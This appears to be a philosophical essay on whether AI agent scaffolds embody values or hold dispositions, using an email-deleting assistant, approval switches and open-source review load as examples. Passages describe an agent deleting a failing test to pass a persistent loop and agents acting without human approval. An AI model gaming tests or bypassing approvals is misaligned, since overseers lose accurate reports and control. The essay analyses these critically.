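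In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reject adoption outright, but only for one class of agent. They rank systems on five levels. At the first, the model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between branches of the program, and at the third, it chooses a function and its inputs. At the fourth, it decides whether the loop continues, but people still determine which functions exist. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code, and the paper lists "System" under "Who's in control?"

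To judge the levels, Mitchell and colleagues collected product descriptions, industry surveys, news reports and research, and listed 14 values that agents might serve or harm. They concluded that risks to privacy, safety and security grow as people hand over control. Agents could save time or waste it, depending on how many errors people have to find afterward. Security is one reason they draw the line after the fourth level. Up to that level, developers control what code the agent can reach and can block it from contacting outsiders. Beyond it, an agent that writes its own code may create a security breach that no developer foresaw.

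They found no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against these risks. However, their ratings are judgments based on reading, and they did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. They also present the opposing argument, that artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as hunger and climate change, but they respond that people should keep some control over any such system. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people averted disaster by checking other warning systems.

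Full autonomy meets Winner's strict test, but only by definition, because a system with all the control requires people to have none. It is harder to say which systems are fully autonomous. In the table, an agent is fully autonomous if the model creates and runs new code. Elsewhere Mitchell and colleagues add that it must be able to do so "beyond predefined constraints". Claude Code routinely writes and runs code, but normally under permission settings, so it is fully autonomous by the table's definition but not by the narrower one.

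If the table is right, it is too late for a yes-or-no choice, because developers have already built such agents and many people use them. The argument is better under the narrower definition, where Mitchell and colleagues oppose scaffolds that put no enforceable limit on the code a model runs. Whether to set such limits is a choice of features, which makers and operators face whenever they decide whether to use a sandbox, which commands need approval and who can stop a run. The paper's practical proposals, such as reliable override systems and clear boundaries for operation, are also about features.

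### Who decides what agents can do

Makers and operators choose features within limits that others have set. In an August 2026 paper, Gamba and colleagues study how those limits come about. They draw on Winner and the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, and use "constitutive politics" to mean struggles over the infrastructure an agent runs on, the knowledge it can use, and the priorities in its configuration, including default settings. In the inbox example, Google's permission scopes are infrastructure, and the mail the assistant can read is its knowledge. Its priorities include the firm's line about short inboxes and the default of sending without approval.

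Agents are too new to have much history, so Gamba and colleagues compared four older technologies that also promised to act for their users: ad blockers, recommender systems, automated investment advisers and spam filters. Their best evidence comes from ad blockers. In 2019 Google announced a new interface for extensions to its Chrome browser. Extensions could previously inspect each network request and cancel it on the spot, but the new interface requires them to submit their rules in advance, and Chrome caps how many can be active. Google didn't ban any ad blockers, and it gave security and speed as its reasons for the change. Firefox kept the old interface, and the ad blocker uBlock Origin still works in full there. The volunteers and their block lists were the same for both browsers, so the difference came from the browser. Developers still disagree about how much blocking Chrome users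 lost in practice.

Spam filters show how users can gain and lose at the same time. Volunteers once kept public lists of abusive senders, and people argued openly about who belonged on them. Large mail providers then trained filters on data that only they had. Inboxes became much cleaner, but a sender whose mail disappears now has little idea why and nowhere to object. Gamba and colleagues accept that the new filters were better at catching spam, but leave open whether inboxes could have become cleaner without people losing their say in who gets blocked.

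Gamba and colleagues expect something similar to happen with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and gave it to a new industry body, the Agentic AI Foundation, in December 2025. Anyone can read the specification and propose a change, but companies including Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI hold the seats on the governing board. User organisations have no formal standing, and people harmed by a decision have no procedure for challenging it. By contrast, the World Wide Web Consortium's design principles put users' interests above those of the people who write web pages. Gamba and colleagues want the foundation to give users' representatives a formal role and create a way to contest decisions.

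Part of this argument needs more support. The board powers that Gamba and colleagues list cover budgets, investments and membership, so they don't show that the companies on the board settle each technical rule. The protocol also leaves many decisions to scaffold makers, such as whether a delete tool requires confirmation. Gamba and colleagues acknowledge that four cases from the United States and Europe can suggest but not establish what will happen to agents. They add that giving users more power is not always good, since some users want to hurt people.

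Their idea of a political act is also very broad. They count Google's redesign as one because somebody with an interest in the outcome chose among alternatives. Nearly every commercial design decision fits that description, so their definition is open to Pitt's charge of triviality. Their more substantial claim is that some decisions remove the means of reversing them. For instance, when mail providers began using private data to filter spam, the volunteers lost what they would have needed to compete.

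Winner would presumably approve of the paper's timing, since the protocol's developers were still revising it in July 2026. In a prize speech, *The Democratic Shaping of Technology* (2021), he complained that scholars tend to warn the public about technologies only once they are too established to change.

### Does the power lie in the artifact or around it?

A sceptic could accept everything said about Chrome and spam filters but attribute it to the companies involved. Social constructivists, who study how groups of people shape and interpret technologies, have made this kind of objection to Winner for decades. In his version, Joerges argues that the power people see in a building or device comes from authorisation rather than from its form. Authorisation means the accepted rules about who owns a thing, who may use it and who can speak for it, and those rules change while the thing stays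 the same.

Joerges distinguishes this from two related views. The sociologist Bruno Latour wrote that an automatic door closer discriminates against people carrying packages. On his account, the door has this effect only in combination with the package and the person. Steve Woolgar, before his article with Cooper, had objected that Winner presents one contestable account of what a technology does as its definite effect.

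Latour's point is plainly true of the inbox. The delete tool could do nothing until the firm connected its mailboxes and Google granted access, and if the firm had kept backups, the employee would have recovered her receipt. Joerges's contrast between form and authorisation is harder to apply. On a parkway, the regulations that ban buses are separate from the stone bridge. In a scaffold, the rule about who may delete mail is a permission setting, and the same software both stores and enforces it. So if the power lies in authorisation, some of it lies in the scaffold. Joerges could fairly answer that an account owner can change the setting, and that the important question is who gets to be the account owner.

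Winner had replied to a simpler form of the objection in 1980. He agreed that social and economic conditions shape technology, and thought this idea helped correct the belief that machines drive history by themselves. Taken literally, though, the idea would mean that technical things don't matter at all, and that anyone who knew who paid for a harvester would have no need to examine the machine itself.

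Winner (1993) later gave a sharper answer in *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, accusing constructivists of explaining why one design prevailed over its rivals and then losing interest in what it did to people. He argued that they also set moral questions aside and overlooked groups with no voice in the design. The supplier in the inbox example, who receives a promise that no person made, belongs to such a group. A careful history of how the scaffold maker, the firm and Google arrived at their arrangement might never mention him.

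This is a good reason to study consequences, but it doesn't show that they come from the design. An effect can be serious and still depend on a combination, as Latour says. We can test this by changing one part of the combination and keeping the rest the same. Comparing Chrome with Firefox comes close to such a test, because the volunteers and their lists stayed the same. Google's position explains why only Chrome's interface changed. After that change, what a Chrome user could block depended on the interface.

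## The case that tools embody what they are designed for or make easy

Google's redesign changed what Chrome users could block, but a neutralist can accept that and still deny that the interface embodies any value. To show that it does, a critic needs a rule for deciding which of an artifact's effects count. Some philosophers look at what the makers designed the artifact for, and others at what it enables people to do, so a scaffold can embody a value under one rule but not another.

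### Designed for a value

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, who compared sea dikes with knives, start from the makers' purpose. As Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, explains their account, an artifact embodies a value if:

1. its makers designed it for that value, and
2. the properties they gave it can achieve the value, or contribute to it, in suitable circumstances.

The artifact must also serve the value because of its design, so a lucky side effect doesn't count. A sea dike embodies safety because it was designed to keep people safe and its design does so. A dike made of loose sand would not, however good the engineers' intentions, because it wouldn't keep people safe. A kitchen knife doesn't either, because its makers designed it only to cut.

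Van de Poel and Kroes distinguish between the value designers intend, the value an artifact embodies, and the value people realise by using it. If the makers of the read-and-draft email assistant intended user control, the scaffold embodies that value, because a person has to send each message. An employee who sends every draft without reading it doesn't realise that value, but the design isn't at fault.

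Miller offers a condition that doesn't mention intentions. An artifact may be said to embody the values of a function if the function is value-laden, the artifact needs certain physical features to perform it effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification. One of his examples is the iPhone XS, which reportedly smoothed wrinkles in selfies using a custom image processor. Miller says it is hard to know exactly what the processor does because Apple doesn't disclose the details. But he argues that if some of its abilities were useful only for flattering selfies, it would embody social and aesthetic values.

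Miller's principle can probably cover a delete function as well as a chip. Although the phrase "physical features" seems to leave out software, he also argues that content always needs a material form, such as data on a drive.

The last part of the condition is too easy to escape. Miller uses the bars on city benches as a clear case of hostility to homeless people, but the bars also give elderly people something to push against when standing up. A city might be insincere in giving this reason, but the reason is sensible. General-purpose software nearly always has some respectable use of this kind. Miller intends his condition to be sufficient but not necessary, so an artifact that doesn't meet it may still embody a value. He accepts that it doesn't cover some of his own examples, such as an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's.

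### Identical copies

The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks it is a mistake to tie an artifact's values to its designers' intentions. Tollon reports that one of his objections is that nobody can change what a designer intended. On that view, an artifact could lose its original value by ceasing to serve it but could never acquire a different one, even though people often put old things to new uses.

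Klenk also doubts that we can reliably find out what designers intended, since many different aims could lead to the same design. Documents help, but they are not enough when two people make identical things. Suppose one engineer designs a device and records its purpose, and another makes an exact copy for a very different purpose and records that. On the intention-based account, the two devices could differ in value even though they are physically the same.

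This could easily happen with open-source software. Suppose a charity publishes a scaffold that searches public records for elderly people living alone and drafts letters offering them money for heating. The charity states in the design notes that the aim is to keep them warm. A gang copies every file unchanged but enters the details of a fake grant instead of a real one. If copying software for a new purpose counts as designing it, the charity's copy embodies care and the gang's embodies fraud, even though the files are identical. If it doesn't count, the gang's copy also embodies care for the people the gang is using it to defraud.

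Open-source projects often keep a record of who wrote each line and why, which makes the designers' aims easier to discover. But we can't determine from that record whether the charity's purpose or the gang's should count.

Van de Poel and Kroes could reply that identical things often differ because of their histories. A perfect copy of a five-dollar bill is still counterfeit because of who printed it. This reply makes the result less absurd, but it also supports Pitt's view that only people have values. If the charity's copy and the gang's copy differ only in what each group had in mind, the values seem to belong to the groups. Tollon similarly objects that this account seems to put the values in the designers' heads.

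Heyndels tries to save the intention-based account by including the intentions of later users. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel didn't intend dynamite for killing people, but others have used it for that, which may partly explain why people kept making it. Heyndels would say that an artifact's value has changed if it began with a good purpose but people mostly use it for bad ones. This answers Klenk's objection about change, but not the one about copies. If the gang sends ten times as many letters as the charity and we count all uses together, the charity's scaffold becomes bad even though the charity did nothing differently. If we judge each copy by its own uses, identical files differ in value again.

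### What an artifact enables

Klenk's own account leaves designers out. An artifact embodies a value if it gives certain subjects, in certain conditions, an ability we have reason to welcome, and a disvalue if we have reason to oppose that ability. Klenk takes the idea of an affordance from the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that we perceive our surroundings partly as opportunities for action. A desk affords writing to an adult but may afford shelter to an animal.

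Klenk argues that affordances are objective, even though they depend on who is there to use them. He compares them to colour. We may define red things as those that look red to normal observers in normal conditions, but a tomato in a dark cupboard is still red. Similarly, a delete tool affords deletion even when nobody is using it.

On this account, the charity's copy and the gang's have the same values because they would give the same people the same abilities in the same conditions. A scaffold's values can change, for instance when an operator connects it to real bank accounts. But the account also implies that the charity's scaffold embodies a disvalue, since it makes lonely people easier for anyone to find.

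The step from abilities to values needs more defence than Klenk gives it, at least in Tollon's summary. Klenk argues that affordances help people exercise dispositions such as curiosity, that curiosity is valuable in itself, and that the conditions that enable it can also be valuable in themselves. A neutralist could reply that many things, such as food, enable curiosity without embodying its value.

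### Three features of a scaffold

The three accounts differ on whether common features of scaffolds for writing software embody values. One such feature is a command-line tool, which lets the model run any command a person could type. For van de Poel and Kroes, it is like a knife, because its makers designed it to run commands, which can back up a company's files or destroy them. Miller's condition doesn't apply either, because running commands isn't a value-laden function. But on Klenk's account, the tool has many values at once. It lets the model test a program, which the user has reason to welcome, and erase her disk, which she has reason to oppose. If the operator runs the agent in a sandbox that contains only copies of the user's files, most of the harmful ability disappears.

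A persistent loop sends the model back to work whenever it stops before passing some check. Its makers may have designed it to save users the time they would spend watching the model. If it does save them time, van de Poel and Kroes can say that it embodies that modest value. If it mostly runs up bills on tasks the model can't do, then, like the dike made of sand, it doesn't embody the value it was designed for.

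Now suppose the check is a set of tests, and the model fails to repair the program, so it deletes the test that keeps failing. Nobody designed the loop for cheating, so on the intention-based account the cheating doesn't affect the loop's values. Klenk would have to include it, because each extra attempt gives the model another opportunity to cheat. Miller's condition doesn't apply, since a maker can justify the loop by pointing out that models sometimes stop too early.

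The accounts differ most over a switch that turns approvals off. The switch helps determine whether a person or the agent makes a decision, so its function is value-laden, unlike that of running a command. It still fails Miller's test, because a developer who leaves an agent working overnight in a sandbox has a good reason to turn approvals off. But the approval prompt probably passes. It gives a person the final say, which requires the pause, and there is little other reason to make software stop and wait. Even a maker who adds the prompt only to shift blame onto the user has to do that by giving her the decision. So Miller could say that the prompt embodies user control and that the switch lets people remove it.

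For Van de Poel and Kroes, whether the switch that turns approvals off embodies autonomy depends on why its makers added it. It could if they wanted users to choose how closely to supervise the agent, but not if they only wanted the agent to finish more tasks, even if the code is the same. Klenk considers the makers' reasons irrelevant and looks at what the switch enables where it is used. In a real mailbox, turning approvals off lets a model make promises that no employee has read, whereas in a test mailbox those promises reach nobody.

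A scaffold's features also affect one another. With approvals on, for example, the command-line tool only lets the model propose commands. So it would be a mistake to assess each feature separately and add up their values. Klenk's test is the most useful of the three for an operator deciding what to install, because it doesn't require knowing the makers' motives. The operator does need to know what the makers were trying to do to judge whether they deserve credit for a good result.

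### Enabling and encouraging

Klenk describes affordances in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He says that an artifact makes certain actions more likely, but also that it does so only if the subject already aims at them. A ladder makes a burglary more likely to succeed if someone has already decided to break in, but it doesn't follow that the ladder encourages anyone to become a burglar.

The difference is easier to see if we divide the chance of an action into two parts:

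chance of the action = chance that someone tries × chance of success if they try

An artifact encourages an action only if it makes someone more likely to try it. If it only helps people who have already decided to act, it makes them more likely to succeed. A more reliable tool for deleting emails might therefore lead to more deletions without encouraging them. To test whether a scaffold encourages deletion, an experimenter should count how often the model requests it as well as how many emails are deleted.

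Tollon adds that an affordance can mean different things to different people. A path through a forest may be merely a way out for one walker and the way home for another. Tollon also distinguishes affordances by their force, which can be inviting or demanding. Tollon thinks an AK-47 and a small handgun both afford killing, but that the AK-47 does so with greater force.

Tollon's pension example is better than the gun example, where he explains the difference partly by what each gun's designers had in mind. Klenk's account was supposed to do without designers' intentions. When British employers began enrolling workers in pensions automatically and letting them opt out, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37 percentage points, according to a study Tollon cites. Workers who could already join a pension gained no new ability, but many more of them ended up in one.

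The same is true of the approvals switch. A scaffold that arrives with approvals off can give users the same abilities as one that arrives with them on, since anyone can change the setting. An account based only on abilities would therefore treat the two alike. Tollon's idea of force lets us say that the first pushes users towards unsupervised use.

### The user or the model

Klenk's condition refers to "certain subjects". With a ladder it is obvious who they are, but with an agent there are at least two candidates, the user and the model. A delete tool lets an employee have her inbox tidied by asking, and it also lets the model delete her receipt. She has reason to welcome the first ability and oppose the second.

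The choice of subject also matters because Klenk requires that the subject already aim at the action. If the employee is the subject, the scaffold doesn't afford deleting her receipt on this reading, because she never aimed to delete it, even though the receipt is gone. If the model is the subject, we have to decide whether it can aim at anything. We could avoid that question by asking only what the model tends to do when it has the tool, but this gives up the requirement as Klenk states it.

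Tollon's additions are harder to apply to models than to people. He explains why an affordance matters to someone through their memories, values and commitments, and he explains force partly through human biases, such as giving too much weight to what comes first. A model might have similar biases, but we can't assume so just because people do.

Unlike a ladder, however, a scaffold can supply instructions that make an action relevant. In the inbox example, the firm's line about keeping inboxes short gives the model a reason to use the delete tool. If a scaffold maker put that line in the default prompt, the scaffold would provide both the delete tool and a standing request to keep inboxes short. The model would then "already aim" at deletion, so far as it aims at anything, partly because of the scaffold. Klenk's two descriptions therefore differ less for scaffolds than for ladders.

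A claim that a scaffold encourages some behavior should say whether it affects the user or the model. "This scaffold encourages deletion" could mean that people ask for more deletions when they use it, or that the model requests more deletions for the same request from the user. A maker could cause either without the other. A large button marked "clean up" might affect only the user, while a change to the delete tool's description, which the user never sees, might affect only the model.

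### Bad uses and unintended effects

A neutralist will object that every tool makes something bad possible. Someone can strangle a neighbour with a phone cable or plan a robbery in a spreadsheet. If each such possibility made a tool value-laden, every tool would be, and calling a scaffold value-laden would tell us very little.

Van de Poel and Kroes can avoid this result because nobody designs phone cables for strangling. But their answer also excludes harm that a tool causes regularly but unintentionally. Imagine an email scaffold hides messages with many spelling mistakes because its makers wanted to block spam. Suppliers writing in their second language would then wait longer for replies. The makers didn't intend this, so on the intention-based account the filter doesn't embody unfairness.

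Heyndels does want to include such cases. He distinguishes two kinds of function, either of which can be unintended. A *system function* is something a thing contributes to what a larger system can do, as screws help a bookcase hold books. An *aetiological function* is an effect that helps explain why the thing exists or why people keep it. For example, a totem pole may strengthen a tribe's sense of identity, and this may help explain why the tribe keeps the pole, even if no member has ever thought about that effect.

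Heyndels holds that a technology that contributes to social inequality goes against the value of fairness, whatever its makers intended. The spelling filter would do so if it regularly disadvantaged foreign suppliers. But he admits that the idea of a system function is "extremely inclusive", since even a water bottle on someone's desk contributes to the global economy. He therefore concentrates on harmful contributions to inequality and asks for data on them. The demand for data is sensible because it separates a regular pattern from an isolated misuse. The focus on inequality is harder to justify as a general rule, since an agent that deleted everyone's mail equally would still do harm.

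The aetiological account of function provides a narrower test, which is whether an effect helps explain why a design was kept. Suppose engineers judge their scaffold by how many tasks it finishes. Versions that don't wait for human approval finish more, so the engineers keep removing approval steps. Leaving people out would then help explain why the design survived, even if none of the engineers saw it that way, and so would be part of the design's function rather than just a side effect. The company's test results might show this.

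We can also answer the neutralist by using Tollon's idea of force to compare designs. A command-line tool and a tool that only runs tests can both cause trouble, but a model can do much more damage with the command line. We can accept that every tool has bad uses and still say that one design makes them easier or more tempting than another. On this approach, the neutralist is partly right, because calling a scaffold value-laden tells us little unless we say what we are comparing it with.

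### How cheap actions add up

Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, argues against a different claim of neutrality, that an invention can have bad consequences on balance only if its users have vicious preferences or act out of ignorance. Morrow calls a preference vicious if someone deserves condemnation merely for having it, as with a wish to see innocent people hurt. All others count as "minimally decent", including ordinary impatience and a reluctance to make large sacrifices for strangers.

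He starts from the idea that inventions reduce the money, time or effort needed to achieve some goal. Suppose Iris loves musicals and lives three hours' travel from New York. She can see a Broadway show, which she would enjoy more, or a local production. Let *B* be the value to her of the Broadway show, *L* the value of the local one and *c* the value she gives up for each hour of travel. Ignoring the short trip to the local theatre, she goes to New York if *B* − 6*c* is greater than *L*. Then a fast train reduces the journey to an hour each way, so she goes if *B* − 2*c* is greater than *L*. If *B* − *L* is between 2*c* and 6*c*, she now goes to New York because of the train, although her tastes are the same.

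The example of Iris also helps with the puzzle about encouragement. She already wanted to see Broadway shows, so the train didn't give her a new aim, but she now makes a trip she hadn't been making. An artifact can therefore lead people to try something they already found attractive, as well as help those who had already decided to do it.

Morrow argues that choices that are reasonable and harmless individually can do harm when many people make them. For example, industrial equipment makes overfishing easy. If too many crews take more than their share, a crew that holds back loses income without saving the fish. Everyone ends up with less than if they had all fished moderately, an outcome nobody wanted.

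Coding agents could create the same problem for open-source projects, where volunteer maintainers review changes that other people submit. Suppose the maintainers have ten hours a week between them and each review takes half an hour. Writing a change takes an outsider four hours, so only 15 arrive each week, and the maintainers can review them all. If agents cut the outsider's work to ten minutes and 100 changes arrive each week, reviewing them would take 50 hours. Useful changes would wait behind poor ones, and eventually the maintainers would stop accepting changes from outsiders.

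Each contributor in this example only wants to fix a bug and perhaps get some credit for it. A contributor who held back would save the maintainers half an hour of review out of 50 hours and leave her own bug unrepaired. The agent has made changes much easier to write, but the maintainers still have to review them.

The scaffold's design affects how bad this gets. A persistent loop lets contributors leave the agent working, and with approvals off they can submit code they have never read. If the scaffold required them to read and confirm each change, submitting one would take longer, and fewer people would bother. Morrow thinks we can more often predict which of several designs will do the least harm than whether an invention will make the world worse overall. He compares two versions of a website about political candidates. If it were hard to use, well-funded groups would still use it but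 most voters wouldn't, so how the site presents the data could affect who has power.

Impatience can have similar effects on a single person. Morrow argues that television draws people away from activities that would reward them more in the long run, such as learning an instrument. A user who turns off approvals saves a few minutes today but may lose something important next month. Morrow also suggests accounting for people with mixed motives by subtracting a penalty for acting badly from what they would gain. If cheating would gain someone four units and the penalty from their conscience is five, they won't cheat, but they might if a tool raised the gain to six.

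Morrow keeps people's preferences fixed, which may understate the effect. Tollon argues that artifacts can also change what people value. Microwave ovens made it easy to heat a frozen meal for one, and on his account people came to value eating alone more.

Some defenders of neutrality would say that the fishing crews and the contributors are at fault because they put themselves first. Morrow answers that morality doesn't require constant sacrifice, especially when one person's sacrifice would achieve almost nothing. He adds that if nearly everyone has these failings, designers should treat them as part of the conditions in which people will use a technology. Blaming the users alone would be like blaming the harm from a toxic insecticide on the human body's vulnerability to poison.

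Danaher is less forgiving in his post for the IEET, where he says he thinks a fisherman who understands the problem and overfishes anyway deserves some blame. This seems right, and it applies equally to a contributor who has read the maintainers' appeal for fewer submissions. But it doesn't show that the tools are neutral. The contributors were no more selfish after they got agents than before, so their selfishness can't explain why submissions rose from 15 to 100.

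Pitt could accept this whole argument, because a technology can make an action easier without containing a value. Morrow shows that a technology can lead decent people to do harm, but not that the technology itself contains anything bad. That may be the more useful result for someone designing a scaffold, since it gives her a reason to change the design whether or not she thinks artifacts contain values.

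Danaher also points out that making tasks easier can help people cooperate, for example by making it simpler to check whether everyone is keeping to an agreement. The maintainers could use an agent of their own to test and summarise each submission. If this cut a review from half an hour to six minutes, they could review all 100 changes in their ten hours.

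## Whether a disposition can belong to a scaffold at all

To say that a scaffold encourages deletion is to attribute a tendency to it, and a sceptic may doubt that a scaffold can have one. Without a model, a scaffold is a set of files that doesn't request or delete anything. So perhaps only the model has dispositions, or only the agent that the model and scaffold form together.

An idle scaffold could still have a disposition, since a glass is fragile even when nothing strikes it. But a model does much more than trigger the scaffold. In the inbox example, the model chose which emails to delete, so the sceptic can reasonably ask why we should attribute any of that behaviour to the scaffold.

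### What it takes to have a disposition

According to the *simple conditional analysis*, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if the stimulus occurred. On this analysis, the email assistant is disposed to delete mail when asked to tidy an inbox if it would delete mail if someone made that request.

Philosophers have found several kinds of counterexample, and scaffolds can produce all of them. A fragile glass packed in foam wouldn't break if struck, but most people would say it was still fragile. Philosophers call the foam a *mask*. An approval prompt works in much the same way. If the model requests 280 deletions and the employee refuses them all, no mail disappears, but the model is as disposed to request deletions as before.

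Some dispositions disappear under the conditions that would trigger them. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) imagines a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass and would cast a spell to toughen it the moment anyone struck it. The glass is fragile, but it would not break if struck. A scaffold could do something similar by passing every request that mentions deletion to a more cautious model. The agent would be disposed to handle mail recklessly, but it would lose that disposition when someone asked it to delete mail.

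The analysis can also credit a thing with a disposition it lacks. In another of Lewis's examples, a man who hates styrofoam hears someone strike a styrofoam dish and tears it apart. The dish breaks after being struck, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, a scaffold might empty the mailbox whenever the model's closing message contained the word "tidy", so mail would disappear even if the model had no tendency to delete it.

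Lewis's own analysis relies on *intrinsic* properties, which a thing has regardless of its surroundings. He holds that a thing has a disposition if one of its intrinsic properties would combine with the stimulus to cause the response, as long as the thing kept that property for long enough. That property must also be all that the thing itself needs to contribute. If a glass would have to gain some further property before it could break, it isn't fragile yet. The relevant property of a glass is its structure. For a model it would be the weights, and for a scaffold the code and the text stored with it.

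As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this solves the problem of the sorcerer but not the foam, because the packed glass keeps its structure and still doesn't break. Lewis prefers to describe the stimulus more exactly and say that the glass is disposed to break if struck without packing. He allows that the choice between this and talk of masks may be "book-keeping". The philosophers Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen maintain that a packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck. An operator deciding whether to turn approvals off can ignore this dispute, since the deletions will happen whichever theory is right.

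A more practical difficulty is that a model may do different things on different runs of the same task. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman hold that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the cases where the stimulus occurs, and that it is more disposed than another thing if it would respond in more of them. Critics object that there are infinitely many possible cases and no agreed way to weigh them. An experimenter can avoid this problem by fixing a list of tasks, but the result then applies only to tasks like those.

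### The key and the lock

Lewis also believed that all dispositions are intrinsic, so two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature must have the same ones. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argued against this in 2003. A key has the power to open a particular door. If a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses that power, although the key itself has not changed. McKitrick concludes that some dispositions are *extrinsic*, meaning that a thing can have one while its perfect duplicate does not.

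Her argument relies on four things a disposition involves: a manifestation, circumstances in which it occurs, a true statement about what the object would do, and a phrase that names the disposition. The key has all four. The door opens when someone turns the key in the lock, it would open if someone turned the key now, and we speak of the key's "power to open the door".

Seungbae Park replies in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* that a simpler definition is enough. An object has a disposition, in Park's view, if it would interact with another object in a certain manner under a certain condition. It is then natural to say that the key is disposed to open locks of a certain shape, and still is after the locksmith's visit. McKitrick and Park would expect the same doors to open, so no experiment with keys could show which of them is right.

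Lewis defends the intrinsic view with the example of Willie, a weak pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because his very big brother is strong and willing to fight. Lewis thinks the disposition that protects Willie belongs to the brother. This is convincing because Willie contributes nothing to the fight. A key is different, since its shape helps to open the door. A scaffold would be like Willie if it merely contained a reckless model, but it would be like the key if its own design helped cause the harm.

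### The model, the pair or the scaffold

The best argument for attributing the disposition to the model comes from Lewis's principle that intrinsic duplicates have the same dispositions. The model's weights are identical in both inbox scaffolds, so its dispositions must be too. On this view, a scaffold can only reveal those dispositions, by presenting the model with different stimuli, or mask them, by blocking its requests, so the delete tool just let the model do something it was already disposed to do.

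This view is coherent, but it gives a model a separate disposition for every combination of prompt, tools and memory that anybody might write. To know which one would take effect, an operator would still have to examine the scaffold. Lewis's principle also applies to scaffolds. Two copies of the same scaffold are duplicates, so any dispositions they have stay the same whichever model an operator installs.

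Lewis himself gives an argument for attributing the disposition to the pair. If he and a certain coloured disc came together, the disc would cause him to have a sensation of yellow. We could say that the disc is disposed to affect Lewis, that Lewis is disposed to respond to it, or that the system made up of both has the disposition. Ordinarily, he writes, "it does not matter which we say". It matters when the same scaffold makes one model more destructive and another less so, because then we can't describe either part's tendency without mentioning the other. Some engineers already work on this assumption. Zhang and colleagues call effective scaffold design "inherently model-specific", and *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) recommends that evaluators treat the model and scaffold together as the thing they are testing. That is sensible advice about testing, but each part may also have dispositions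 of its own.

The scaffold might also be disposed to push whatever model runs in it in one direction, even if the model does the damage directly. Lewis points out that HIV, to simplify slightly, kills people indirectly, by weakening their defences so that other infections kill them. We still call it a lethal virus. A scaffold that removes safeguards could likewise be disposed to cause the loss of emails, even though a model picks which ones.

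This claim is fairly modest. Friend and Kimpton-Nye distinguish dispositions, which they consider relatively uncontroversial, from powers, which philosophers posit to explain why things behave as they do. A scaffold could have a disposition without having a power. The phrase "whatever model it holds" also needs a limit. People who call arsenic poisonous usually mean poisonous to humans, and a claim about a scaffold should similarly say which models it covers.

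### A two-by-two test

An experiment that varies both the scaffold and the model can help to choose between these answers. Suppose an experimenter runs each of two models in each of two scaffolds on the same inbox tasks and records how often the agent deletes an email that the user needed. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B, if it affects both models alike | Scaffold B, if it affects them in opposite ways |
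|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Model 2 | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| Average | 20% | 40% | 20% |

If scaffold B raises the rate from 20% to 40% in both models, the results support attributing a disposition to the scaffold. Someone installing a third model in scaffold B would have some reason to expect more lost mail, even without knowing much about that model.

If model 1 rises to 40% and model 2 falls to 0%, the average stays at 20%. An experimenter who looked only at averages would conclude that the scaffold made no difference, when in fact it had changed both models' behaviour by 20 percentage points. This is an interaction effect, and its size is the difference between the two changes:

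(40 − 20) − (0 − 20) = 40 percentage points

The same calculation gives zero when both models rise to 40%. An interaction as large as the earlier one favours attributing the disposition to the model and scaffold together, because we could no longer predict from the scaffold alone which way a new model would move.

If each model deleted mail at the same rate in both scaffolds, say 10% for one model and 30% for the other, the obvious choice would be to attribute the disposition to the model. If both rates doubled in scaffold B, someone who attributes dispositions only to models could still say that both models had always been disposed to delete more mail when given scaffold B's prompt and tools. The test can't refute this description, but it can show that the description leaves out a pattern across models that would help an operator choose a scaffold.

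Real results would probably be messier. Suppose scaffold B raises one model's rate from 20% to 40% and the other's from 5% to 10%. There is an interaction if we measure the change in percentage points, since the increases are 20 and 5, but not if we measure it as a ratio, since both rates doubled. Either way, the scaffold raises both models' rates, so some of the disposition can still belong to the scaffold.

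With ten independent runs for each combination, chance could easily produce a gap between 20% and 40%, because the standard error of that difference is about 20 percentage points. With 100 runs, the standard error is about six points. A claim about scaffolds in general use also needs a wider range of models than two, however many runs there are.

A rate of zero can also be misleading. Arghal, Chen and colleagues, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, warn that an apparent failure to pursue a goal may reflect a lack of ability. Model 2 might never delete a needed email in scaffold B because it can't fill in the delete tool's inputs correctly, and the traces would show whether it had tried.

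### Goals and beliefs stored as text

The table treats a scaffold as something that raises or lowers a rate. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue that a scaffold's architecture also shapes what kind of agent there is. They describe agents that keep files of plain sentences, which play the roles of beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The model does most of the thinking, like a cerebral cortex, but the surrounding program determines which role each sentence plays.

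Suppose a file contains the sentence "The inbox has fewer than 20 messages." The agent may start deleting mail if the program presents this sentence to the model as a goal, but has nothing to do if the program presents it as an observation.

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town in which Park and colleagues (2023) placed characters run by a language model. The program recorded each character's observations in a memory file, had the model score their importance and draw general conclusions from them, and then gave the relevant ones back to the model to plan the character's day. One character, Sam Moore, woke with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people to vote for him. The model could not have kept up this campaign without the memory file.

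Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design makes agents safer. Researchers once tried to train a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over. People could instead give a language agent the instruction in English. They could also read its goals and plans, and stop it if they found something dangerous. The two philosophers estimate that such agents should reduce the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by roughly a factor of ten.

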